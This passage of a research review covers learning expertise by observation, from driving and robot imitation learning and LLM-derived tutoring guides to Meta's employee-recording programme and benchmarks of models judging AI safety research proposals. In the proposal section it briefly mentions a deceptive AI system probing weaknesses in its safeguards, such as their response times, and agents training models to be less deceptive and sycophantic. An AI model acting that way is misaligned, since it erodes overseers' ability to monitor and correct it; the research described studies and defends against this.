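Researchers often describe the benefit of extra data with a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that relates a model's error to the amount of training data. For example, error might halve whenever the data grows sixteenfold. Such a law is useful for planning, but it describes average error, and a rare event contributes almost nothing to an average.

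Researchers working on driving and robots have recently paid more attention to what the recordings contain. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that successful scaling depends on the distribution of the data as well as its quantity. They worked on events such as roadworks, unusual vehicles and people directing traffic. Ordinary dashboard cameras capture many such events, but a driving model designed for several camera views can't learn from a single forward view. Their system estimates how the camera moved, then generates the missing views.

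The rare event is therefore real, and only its surroundings are synthetic. In effect, the method pools observations from far more drivers, but it can't supply a kind of event that no camera has recorded.

Liu and colleagues gave an existing driving model, Alpamayo R1, different kinds of extra training and tested it on rare events in a simulator.

| Extra training | Collision rate | Driving score (higher is better) |
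|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 0.534 |
| 10,000 randomly chosen driving recordings | 11.1% | 0.716 |
| Rare events filmed with several cameras | 0% | 0.764 |
| Rare events with generated side views | 0% | 0.748 |
| The same, plus generated views of rare events from Waymo's data | 5.6% | 0.748 |

The largest improvement came from training on ordinary driving, which is evidence in favour of observation. Experience of normal traffic evidently helped the model in unusual situations. However, some of the gain may have come simply from extra training of any kind, which could have helped the model adjust to the cameras and the test.

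The advantage of rare events over ordinary ones is less certain because the percentages appear to come from only about 18 test cases. With 18 cases, 11.1% would be two collisions and 5.6% would be one. The generated views did almost as well as real ones, which is useful if it holds in a larger test.

Adding Waymo's collection of rare events improved the scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and roadworks but lowered the score for complex intersections. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the collection having too few intersections where people or traffic cones direct the cars.

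### Demonstrations where the learner fails

Another approach is to ask the expert for the missing examples. DAgger queries the expert about whatever situations the policy reaches, so many of its queries may cover the same weakness. *DISEIL* (Khanal, Kumar and Rana, 2026) instead lets a robot policy practise, sorts its failures into groups with similar positions and timing, and chooses one large and serious group. A language model then writes a request for a demonstration that starts from a suitable position, and a program checks that the robot can physically reach that position before the request goes to the expert.

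They compared this with several versions of DAgger on five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of input. Every method could request 20 demonstrations. The new method had the highest average success rate in all ten settings, with one tie, and beat the best alternative by 2.8 percentage points on average. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, for example, its success rate with camera images rose from 43% before any requests to 93%, while the best version of DAgger reached 89%.

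The choice of demonstrations mattered most when there were few. In the three settings where Khanal and colleagues varied the budget, the average advantage was 9.1 points with ten demonstrations and 2.8 with 40. Removing the grouping and correcting the worst failure each time lowered performance by 4.4 points, more than any other single change. The language models appear to have contributed less.

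All of these methods query an expert, so the comparison tests different ways of asking and doesn't measure how much asking adds to watching the expert. Most of the experts were also programs, which, unlike people, don't get tired or make careless mistakes. The method also needs failures to sort into groups. A simulated robot can produce dozens in an afternoon, but a pump inspection system might run for nine years before it encounters one cracked housing.

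In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to get help before a failure occurs. Their system predicts what will happen over the next few moments and calculates a danger score, a weighted average of the predicted chance of a safety violation and the model's uncertainty. If the score passes a threshold, an expert takes over, and the system learns from what the expert does. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another policy.

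The expert takes over from the policy when the danger score exceeds a threshold, which falls when recent events have differed from the system's predictions. Suppose the danger score is 0.3. On a familiar road the threshold might be 0.5, so the policy keeps driving. On a road where the system's predictions have been poor, the threshold might drop to 0.2, so the expert takes over. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated driving, recorded traffic scenes and tests with a small robot vehicle.

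This resembles a trainee who calls a supervisor when something seems odd, and it takes less of the experts' time than having them watch everything. It works only if the danger affects the score. If the system has no experience of a kind of hazard, its predictions may be both wrong and confident, and it will not call an expert.

### Learning from recorded failures

Expert recordings mostly contain successes, so a policy trained on them gets little information about what to avoid. Adding failures doesn't solve this with behavioural cloning, because it treats every recorded action as one to copy, so a policy cloned from a recording that ends with a robot driving into a wall learns to drive into walls.

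In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train two parts of a system on different data. One part estimates how well things are likely to turn out after each action, and learns from both successes and collisions. The other part chooses the actions and learns only from successes, giving more weight to those the first part rates highly. They tested the system on simulated robots crossing cluttered rooms.

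| Training | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Successes only, with estimates of outcomes | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Successes and failures mixed together | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Failures used only to estimate outcomes | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Compared with ignoring the failures, mixing them in made the robot less safe and keeping them separate made it safer. The differences are small, with 49 collisions in 450 runs for the best method and 59 for behavioural cloning, and results varied between trials. Wang and colleagues also ran the policies on two real robots, where theirs completed the courses and the others collided or got stuck. The demonstrator in these experiments was another trained policy, so they don't show how well the method works with human experts.

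The comparison is relevant to the dangerous pumps that the inspector passed by mistake. A model cloned from the inspector's decisions would learn to pass similar pumps. If the recordings also had outcome labels, a system could use them as examples of mistakes to avoid.

Failures can also show which moments deserve the most attention. Behavioural cloning weights every moment equally, although a small error often does no harm. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) look for the moments when a small error does cause harm. They train an adversary, a second program that makes small changes to a robot's actions to spoil the task. A moment is critical if a small change there makes failure much more likely.

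When a robot picked up a hammer, the critical moment came just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle, because a slight misalignment would make the hammer fall. Simpler measures, such as the distance to the hammer or the size of the movement, did not identify this moment. Ciftci and colleagues report that giving such moments more weight in training improved the policies without changing the demonstrations.

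The expert lined up the gripper correctly every time, so the demonstrations alone could not have shown which moments were critical. The researchers identified those moments by making the robot fail repeatedly. An employer could similarly damage a few pumps on purpose and record which changes in sound or temperature follow, but this would cover only the kinds of damage that someone thinks to try.

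## Language models that infer expertise from records of work

Unlike a cloned driving policy, which learns mostly from its demonstrations, a language model starts with knowledge from a vast amount of text, including manuals, textbooks and accident reports. It can use that knowledge to guess, from a record of an expert's work, why she acted as she did. It can also write out the guess for the expert to check and a trainee to use. If the guesses are good, this would get around the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because nobody would have to ask the expert to explain her reasoning.

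### Decision steps from 320 tutoring exchanges

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on maths tutoring. It used conversations with pupils in the first five years of school that Rose Wang's group had published. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Wang's group asked expert teachers what they would have said instead.

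In one conversation, a pupil said that Mike had ten cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice and the expert both praised the attempt. The novice awarded a point and did nothing about the mistake, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They told it which replies came from experts and asked it to write out the decisions that experts make before they reply. One version of its answer had eight steps:

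1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the pupil's effort.
3. Explain the concept.
4. Ask questions that lead the pupil towards the right answer.
5. Give an example that shows the correct method.
6. Encourage the pupil to try again.
7. Check that the pupil has understood.
8. End with encouragement.

The main comparison was with a framework that Wang's group had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors. In this framework, a tutor works out what kind of error the pupil made, chooses a strategy, and decides what the strategy should achieve. Each step has a menu of options, such as "guess" or "careless" for the kind of error.

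Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write two other guides, one without seeing any exchanges and one from the exchanges but with only three steps. They then ran two tests.

In the first test, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to pupils' mistakes in 122 new conversations. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human they sounded, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

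In the second test, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring each replied to five mistakes. Most of the people read one of the guides first. The researchers measured how far each reply scored below an expert's reply to the same mistake. They left out the score for sounding human, since people had written all the replies.

| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: points above replies written with no guide | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
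|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from 320 exchanges, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from 320 exchanges, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps from the exchanges did best in both tests. They beat the interview framework by 0.246 points in the first test and narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points in the second. Novices who read them scored about the same as the experts, although the estimate is too uncertain to show that the two groups were equal. The effect on any single reply was small, since the choice of guide explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap.

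In the first test, about 60% of the improvement (0.43 of 0.72 points) came from steps that GPT-4o wrote from general knowledge, without observing experts. These steps did about as well as the framework from the interviews. The exchanges added the remaining 0.28 points.

The guide's layout also seems to have mattered. When Cho and colleagues limited GPT-4o to three steps, the novices did no better than with the interview framework, even though the model was given the same 320 exchanges. A beginner can follow an instruction to acknowledge the pupil's effort more easily than a menu of ten strategies. Some of the advantage over the interviews may therefore come from how the two guides present their advice rather than from knowledge the experts couldn't put into words.

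### Style and substance

A language model that imitates an expert can learn her style (how she expresses herself) or the substance of her judgment (what she notices and decides). Oversight depends on the substance. A model that read the pump inspector's reports would soon learn that she writes short, cautious sentences and always mentions the casing temperature. It could then write a convincing report in her style that passes a cracked pump.

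Cho and colleagues' breakdown of the scores helps separate the two. This table shows the advantage of the unrestricted steps over the interview framework.

| | GPT-4o's replies | Novices' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.448 | 0.818 |
| Sounding human | 0.119 | Not scored |
| Usefulness | 0.170 (not significant, P = 0.063) | Not significant (P = 0.646) |

The clear gains were in tone. The caring score alone accounted for about 61% of the advantage in the first test. Usefulness, the score that most closely reflects whether a reply would help the pupil learn, did not improve significantly in either test. It may still have improved a little, since a P value of 0.063 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

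Caring improved because the steps from the exchanges begin with acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60% of the replies written with these steps opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% of those written with the steps that GPT-4o wrote without the exchanges. The interview framework also includes encouragement, but only as one option among many. The experts had therefore been able to put this knowledge into words, and the model mainly made it more prominent.

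Style is also easier to learn from limited examples. An expert's tone appears in all 320 exchanges, while any particular misunderstanding appears in only a few, and a rare one may not appear at all.

### The checks against copying style

Cho and colleagues argue that the model learned more than style. As one check, they varied how many exchanges it read. With one to three exchanges, its guides led to replies that scored higher than the novices' but no better than the experts', and the results were unstable. With many more exchanges, the scores rose above the experts' and levelled off.

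They see this learning curve as a sign that the model was extracting decision patterns. But a model might also need dozens of examples to learn which features of tone are typical of experts, so the curve fits either explanation.

Another check replaced the model's steps with advice from other sources. The steps from the exchanges did better than advice on tutoring writing, with or without its writing terms swapped for maths terms. Overall, they did not significantly outperform general tips from two university and college websites on correcting students. The tips scored as well or better on caring, but the steps scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 points against one set of tips and 0.60 against the other.

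This is the study's best evidence that the model's steps improved the content of the replies and not only their tone. However, the eight steps given to the novices never mention mathematics. They tell the tutor to ask questions and let the pupil try again, which closely matches Cho and colleagues' definition of a useful reply as one that guides pupils to correct themselves instead of giving them the answer. The steps may be good teaching advice, but they do not explain how the expert knew that a drawing would help with the cookies.

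Cho and colleagues also repeated the first test with other models. The overall pattern held when xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored the replies, and when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did all the work themselves. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from the exchanges.

With the two stronger Claude models, though, the steps based on the exchanges were not significantly better than the steps those models wrote without the exchanges. The stronger models' training may already have covered what the exchanges contained. Wang's group had released its work before the end of these models' training data, so the data might even have included descriptions of it. A test of learning by observation therefore has to include a version of the model that has not observed anyone. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the recording knowledge that the model already had.

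### How far the tutoring result reaches

GPT-4o scored the replies in the main tests, so Cho and colleagues asked eight experienced tutors to rate a sample of 40. The tutors' ratings correlated 0.79 with the model's for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The model's scores are therefore less reliable for usefulness, and the tests could have missed a real difference in it.

The experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than the ones GPT-4o wrote with no guide. GPT-4o may already have been about as good as the experts at this task, or the scoring may have missed some of what makes an expert's reply good. Only pupils' later work could settle this, and no pupil saw any of the new replies.

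The exchanges also differ from a recording of the pump inspector. The experts wrote their replies at the researchers' request, about mistakes the researchers had chosen, which is closer to an expert query than to observation. Each exchange also included a novice's reply to the same mistake, which gave the model a comparison between experts and novices that five years of video of one inspector would not contain.

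Finally, the mistakes were ones that young pupils commonly make. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one field, in which experts' behaviour is relatively easy to observe. Their results show that a model can turn many examples of common situations into helpful general advice. The researchers did not test how the model responds to a mistake unlike any in the 320 exchanges.

### Meta's recording programme

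Cho and colleagues suggest that organisations apply their method to records they already keep, such as customer support chats. In April 2026, Meta began to collect far more detailed records. A Reuters report, carried in Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), describes software called the Model Capability Initiative, which Meta was installing on its US employees' computers. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots.

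The software ran on hundreds of websites, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. They included GitHub, where programmers store and review code, and the messaging service Slack.

Meta said it wanted examples of people choosing from dropdown menus, using keyboard shortcuts and doing other basic computer tasks, because its models had trouble with them. A recording suits this purpose well, because almost everything there is to learn about using a dropdown menu is visible in the clicks.

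Senior managers also described larger aims. DIGIT reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in May that AI models were now learning "from watching really smart people do things". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote in a memo that AI agents would eventually do most of the work while people directed and reviewed them. He wanted the agents to see where people had felt the need to step in and do better next time, which would mean learning from human oversight of AI systems.

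Many employees objected. At first they could not opt out, and they worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, or help Meta replace them. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and let some request an exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026).

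Later that month Meta suspended the programme after employees discovered that anyone in the company could open sensitive data from it. eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* lists private conversations and information about staff performance among the affected records. Bosworth said a researcher had put the data in the wrong place and that nobody outside the company had broken in.

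Little is known about what, if anything, Meta's models learned from the recordings. In April a spokesman said Meta would use the data, among other inputs, to train AI agents. In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Business Standard reported that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any models on it. Meta has said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

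In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth said that the programme had been gathering too much repetitive data. "Variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing," he explained, because repeated examples in effect collapse into one. He gave this as the reason for letting more employees opt out, although they had also been demanding it. His point agrees with the kart-racing experiment, where extra laps of good driving did not reduce the number of falls.

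### What leaves no trace on a screen

Suppose a programmer is reviewing an AI system's change to a company's software. The change deletes some old customer records. She scrolls to the deletion, stops for 40 seconds, opens another file, closes it and rejects the change. She remembers that a monthly billing program still reads those records, and that a similar deletion stopped the company's invoices three years ago.

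| Part of her judgment | What a full recording of her screen contains |
|---|---|
| Her decision | The click on "reject" |
| The line that worried her | The line itself, among the 50 others on the screen |
| What she expected to find in the other file | The file, but not what she was looking for |
| Her memory of the failed invoices | Nothing, unless she searches for it or writes about it |
| Other responses she considered | Nothing, unless she starts to carry one out |

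Approvals leave even less evidence of the reviewer's reasoning. A reviewer who studies a change for 40 seconds and finds it safe can produce the same recording as one who waits 40 seconds without reading it and then approves it. A system that learns from both may learn that waiting 40 seconds makes an approval careful, which would be causal confusion.

Some experts also notice what is missing. A reviewer might reject a code change because it lacks a test it needs. The screen doesn't show the missing test, so to explain the rejection, a model must have learned that such changes need one. A language model may well have learned this from other software, which gives it an advantage over a model that only matches actions to images.

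The recording would contain more of her reasoning if she wrote it down. Reviewers often explain a rejection in a comment, and colleagues discuss strange cases in messages. Software that records GitHub and Slack could capture these explanations, including stories about failures from years earlier. This makes office work a better subject for observation than pump inspection, where the inspector may never write anything except "pass" or "reject".

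Measures that protect employees can remove the same information. Zuckerberg told staff that the programme removed as much content as possible. If that included the text of the change and the comment, a model would learn that the programmer paused and clicked "reject" but not what she was rejecting. Occasional snapshots can also miss brief cues. If the software took one every 30 seconds, it would catch a warning shown for three seconds only one time in ten.

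Pausing the recording could create a subtler gap. Meta offered pauses for sensitive tasks, which may be the tasks that matter most in oversight. An auditor who finds possible fraud by a colleague has a good reason to pause the recording before she investigates. If most auditors did this, the recordings would contain years of work on ordinary accounts and hardly any investigations.

Bosworth's idea of learning from the moments when people step in is more promising for rare failures than recording everything. An intervention marks a case where a person disagreed with the AI system, which makes it easier to find a few useful minutes among many hours of routine work. A company with tens of thousands of employees could pool a wide variety of such cases. But the recording would not show whether the person was right to step in, and no intervention would mark a failure that nobody noticed.

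### Adding interviews, exceptions and corrections

Two systems from 2026 try to fill these gaps by going back to the experts. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, starts from the problem that work records leave out much of what experts know. It warns that a record of a successful repair may omit the conditions that made the repair work, and that accounts of rare but serious failures may be passed on only in conversation.

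The system collects work records and interviews the people who made them. For each case it tries to fill in six elements: the context, the cues, the judgment, the action, the limits on what the person may do, and the outcome. If a diagnosis lacks an important measurement, someone looks for it in the records or asks the expert. For a mediator of workplace injury disputes, the limits include being unable to replace a judge and having to refer unresolved disputes elsewhere.

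Several of its design choices are useful for rare failures. It has separate collections for negative examples and for corner cases, unusual situations where the normal approach may not work. It keeps failed actions, even if a later one succeeded. Unlike a linear model, it does not automatically discard knowledge because it is uncommon. It also keeps experts' conflicting views separate instead of merging them into one answer.

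The team tested the system with material from 20 practitioners in different fields. They compared three AI agents on 177 questions and scored their answers on seven aspects.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.63 |
| Language model that could search the original records | 79.75 |
| Language model with the organised cases, rules and exceptions | 89.58 |

Giving the model the records added 9.12 points, and organising the material added another 9.83. The scores do not separate the effect of the interviews from that of the organisation, and the team was evaluating its own product.

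The second system, from Meta, is unrelated to the recording programme. In a post on its engineering blog, Meta describes an AI agent, which it calls an "organizational second brain", that helps experts assess whether products comply with certain requirements. A language model first turns the company's documents into more than 200 short files, which state Meta's position on each question and when it applies. Separate files, called recipes, set out the steps of an assessment. MYCIN's designers had similarly separated medical knowledge from the program that applied it.

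Experts then correct the agent as they work with it. For each correction, the system checks whether the agent could have reached the right answer from the files it had. Suppose a similar agent for pumps approves one with a mislabelled seal:

- If the files explain how to recognise such a seal, the fault lies in the recipe, so the system changes the steps.
- If the files do not mention such seals, the system adds the missing knowledge.
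- If the inspectors disagree about whether the seal is acceptable, the system passes the question to people for discussion.

Before any change takes effect, another agent looks for contradictions without knowing why the change was made. The system then reruns the case that went wrong, along with a set of older cases, and a human expert approves the result. The corrected case joins the set for future tests. The MYCIN team followed nearly the same cycle by hand in the 1970s, but software now does most of the engineer's work.

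Meta reports that after six weeks of development, experts rated the agent's work useful almost all the time, assessments took minutes instead of days, and no correction had undone an earlier one. It gives few exact figures. The lack of undone corrections shows that the agent kept what it had learned, but the old cases used to check this contain only problems that someone has already found.

The agent also refers a question to an expert when the evidence supports more than one reasonable answer. This works if the agent detects that a case is ambiguous. With an unfamiliar failure, it might flag nothing unusual and give a confident answer. An expert who accepted that answer would make no correction, so the failure would never enter the system.

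Neither Cho and colleagues nor Meta reports a test on rare failures. The scores in *KUPAS MASTER* are averages, which could hide poor performance on rare failures. Suppose five of the 177 questions concerned rare failures and all questions counted equally. If the agent's score on those five fell from 90 to zero, its average would drop by only about 2.5 points, and it would still be about seven points ahead of the agent that searched the original records.

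## Judging AI safety research proposals

If AI systems take over much of AI safety research, they will produce far more proposals than anyone can try. Someone will have to tell the good ones from the bad before any results exist, and a poor choice can waste months of work. Mistakes may also stay hidden for years, because much of this research concerns how future AI systems might behave.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far language models share experienced safety researchers' judgment of AI safety research proposals. It did not test whether the models had learned to agree with the experts by watching them, but its results still matter for observation because it also measured how much of the experts' judgment was visible in their scores.

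### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues built their test in five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic research fellowship and worked out what questions might have led to them. With some additions by the team, this gave 45 questions.
2. The same model drafted many answers to each question. The team and the model narrowed these down to three proposals per question, or 135 in all.
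3. Four researchers, from a group of ten, scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). For each question, they also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
4. The four split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
5. The team kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92.

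One question, for example, was how to anticipate attacks that a deceptive AI system might design to exploit weaknesses in its safeguards. One proposal was to test whether such a system learns anything useful from working inside those safeguards, such as how long they take to respond.

The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. They had about six minutes to score each proposal and another four to discuss it.

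Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. Those two had not heard the researcher's arguments, so agreement would not look higher just because one partner had persuaded the other.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
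| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

The experts' first scores agreed only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement fell slightly overall. It rose only among judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident, from 59% to 68%.

Discussion may have worked partly by changing what people felt confident about, as well as which proposal they preferred. The nine-point rise could also be luck, because each of the two figures comes from only about 70 comparisons. But Baig and colleagues found that averaging the two partners' first scores gave just 57%, so the benefit probably did not come merely from combining two opinions.

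Keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised agreement further, to an estimated 77% on the final 92 pairs. This estimate depends on which pairs the team dropped to stay within the limit of ten, and other choices would have given between 70% and 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences.

### What the first scores left out

An AI system that recorded only the experts' first scores would have had about 540 scores but very little evidence of a judgment the experts shared. It might have learned one researcher's personal preferences, if those were stable, without learning which proposals were good.

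The conversations contained much more. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
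| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

An observer should ignore a low score that comes from misreading the proposal, but learn from one given by someone who knows that the technique failed before, because that score reflects the knowledge that oversight needs. The recording shows the same number in both cases. This is a small instance of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, telling people's aims from their mistakes, but here a few minutes of conversation with the reviewer could reveal the reason for the score.

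Even the revised scores can leave out most of what was said. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple project that would check whether attacks on a model's safeguards leave detectable traces. She thought it was a necessary first step and hadn't seen any papers on it. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and cited research that supported another proposal. They agreed to differ, and their rankings hardly changed. The conversation revealed why they preferred different projects, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that it had achieved nothing.

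The nurses in the critical decision studies also explained themselves better when someone asked about a particular case. Here the questions came from another expert who disagreed, and an employer could arrange that without a trained interviewer.

### The models' scores

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the 92 pairs and the researchers' written instructions, and asked which proposal in each pair the researcher had scored higher. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose correctly for 60% of the pairs. The others ranged from 41% to 59%. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

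Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently at random would score about 60% on average. But there are some signs that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% when it could see the questions and 61% when it couldn't.

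Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance at judging AI safety research proposals.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers whose scores produced the 77% estimate had discussed each proposal with a partner, whereas the models answered alone.

When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5's accuracy fell to 31%, while other researchers agreed with the recorded preference 82% of the time. There were only 18 such pairs, but the models' explanations suggest that they did worse because they judged how well each proposal answered the question. They based their choice mainly on this in 42% of these cases, although everyone had been instructed to judge the proposals on their merits instead. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an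 average of 17 percentage points.

The models may also have given too little weight to novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own choices. The models chose mainly by importance, and their judgments of importance had little relationship with the researchers' preferences. A model could therefore have matched the researchers better by relying more on its own judgment of novelty.

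### Supplying the experts' scores and comments

One part of the study comes closer to learning from experts. Baig and colleagues gave the models a record of how the researchers had judged the proposals for 30 questions, then tested them on pairs of proposals for the other 15. The record contained the full text of 90 proposals, with every score, ranking and comment that researchers with medium or strong confidence gave before and after discussion.

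| Model | No guidance | Written instructions | Record only | Instructions and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

Adding the record of 90 worked examples to the written instructions helped two models and made the other three worse. The five models averaged 54.6% both with and without the record. The instructions alone, a page or two of advice, had raised the average by about seven points, so they helped these models more than the examples did.

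Baig and colleagues read the explanations and found that the models often used the record to learn a researcher's habits. In one explanation, the model described a researcher as a cautious scorer who disliked projects based on synthetic data, and predicted the score from that. Such a rule may work for familiar kinds of proposal but fail on a new one, as with the pump system that checks for a red tag.

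The prompt asked the models to predict a particular researcher's scores, so it was reasonable for them to rely on that person's habits. The test was small, and the models read the record before answering but were not trained on it. Training on a much larger record might produce a different result. But the record already included comments and revised scores, which a silent observer would not normally have, and reading it still produced no reliable improvement.

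### A tendency to approve

Agreement about which of two proposals is better does not show whether either is sound. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soundness directly with 1,099 machine learning proposals, not specifically about safety. They removed the results from papers submitted to a leading conference, leaving the hypothesis and the planned experiments. They classed each proposal as sound or weak by the conference reviewers' soundness scores, and left out papers with middling scores.

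Twelve models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. On average, they passed 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the weak ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong, the pass rate fell to 20% for weak proposals, but also to 36% for sound ones.

A simple example shows how little these judgments would help. Suppose a research manager has 100 sound proposals and 100 weak ones.

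| | Sound proposals passed | Weak proposals passed | Share of passed proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Ordinary instructions | 92 | 74 | 55% |
| Strict instructions | 36 | 20 | 64% |

The strict instructions mostly made the models reject more often, without making them much better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. This could be worthwhile for pumps, since wrongly rejecting a sound one only leads to a second inspection. Losing 64 of 100 sound ideas would do a research programme much more harm.

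The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 had the best overall result with ordinary instructions, rejecting 65% of the weak proposals and passing 75% of the sound ones, but it rejected everything with strict instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 was more useful with strict instructions, rejecting 72% of the weak proposals and still passing 66% of the sound ones. Anyone who uses a model as a reviewer therefore needs to test it with the exact instructions it will receive.

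The reviewers had read the complete papers, so they may have marked some proposals down for problems that only the results revealed. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still passed 65% of the proposals that these researchers labeled unsound.

### Letting results decide

AI systems do much better when they can try an idea and measure what happens. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Public benchmarks already existed for each behaviour.

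Five agents worked on each problem at once. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

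Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts and was probably partly due to luck. However, the methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on larger models, so the improvements were real.

The agents did not need to recognise a good proposal in advance, because they had 150 attempts and most of them could fail. Each attempt received a score within the hour, which served as its outcome label in the terms of the pump example. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

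People still had to use judgment to choose the benchmarks. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their method did not generalise, so a careless choice could have produced a model that only looked safer. Chen and colleagues also cite an argument that automated research is most dangerous where no such measure exists and flawed human judgment lets errors through.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar advantage in designing experiments. Models had to solve eight open-ended research problems by planning experiments, which a separate AI system ran, and learning from the results. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Skill at choosing experiments may not carry over to predicting which safety proposals experts will prefer. Baig and colleagues did not test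 Opus 5.5, so its result here can't settle the question.

### Whether the experts are right

Baig and colleagues used expert agreement in place of the truth because many safety questions have no outcome to check. But experts can agree and still be wrong. For example, on the tuberculosis case in MYCIN's evaluation, the three doctors with the highest ratings all missed the disease.

A calculation shows how much depends on whether the experts' errors are independent. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability p. If their errors are unrelated, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

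> agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then means that each expert is right about 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% implies 80% accuracy, and 77% implies about 87%. On this assumption, agreement understates how accurate the experts are, and even noisy first scores contain some knowledge that pooling many experts' scores could recover.

However, experts who share a mistaken belief can agree closely and still be wrong. Baig and colleagues recruited their ten researchers through two organisations in the same field, so the researchers may have read the same papers and adopted the same fashionable views. Comparing each researcher with people outside the discussion guards against one partner persuading the other, but it can't detect a mistaken belief that everyone already held.

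Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert judgment include timely feedback, which gives another reason for caution. Safety researchers rarely learn quickly whether a rejected proposal would have worked, because nobody carries it out. Strong confidence was associated with higher agreement after discussion, but that is not evidence that confident judgments were more accurate.

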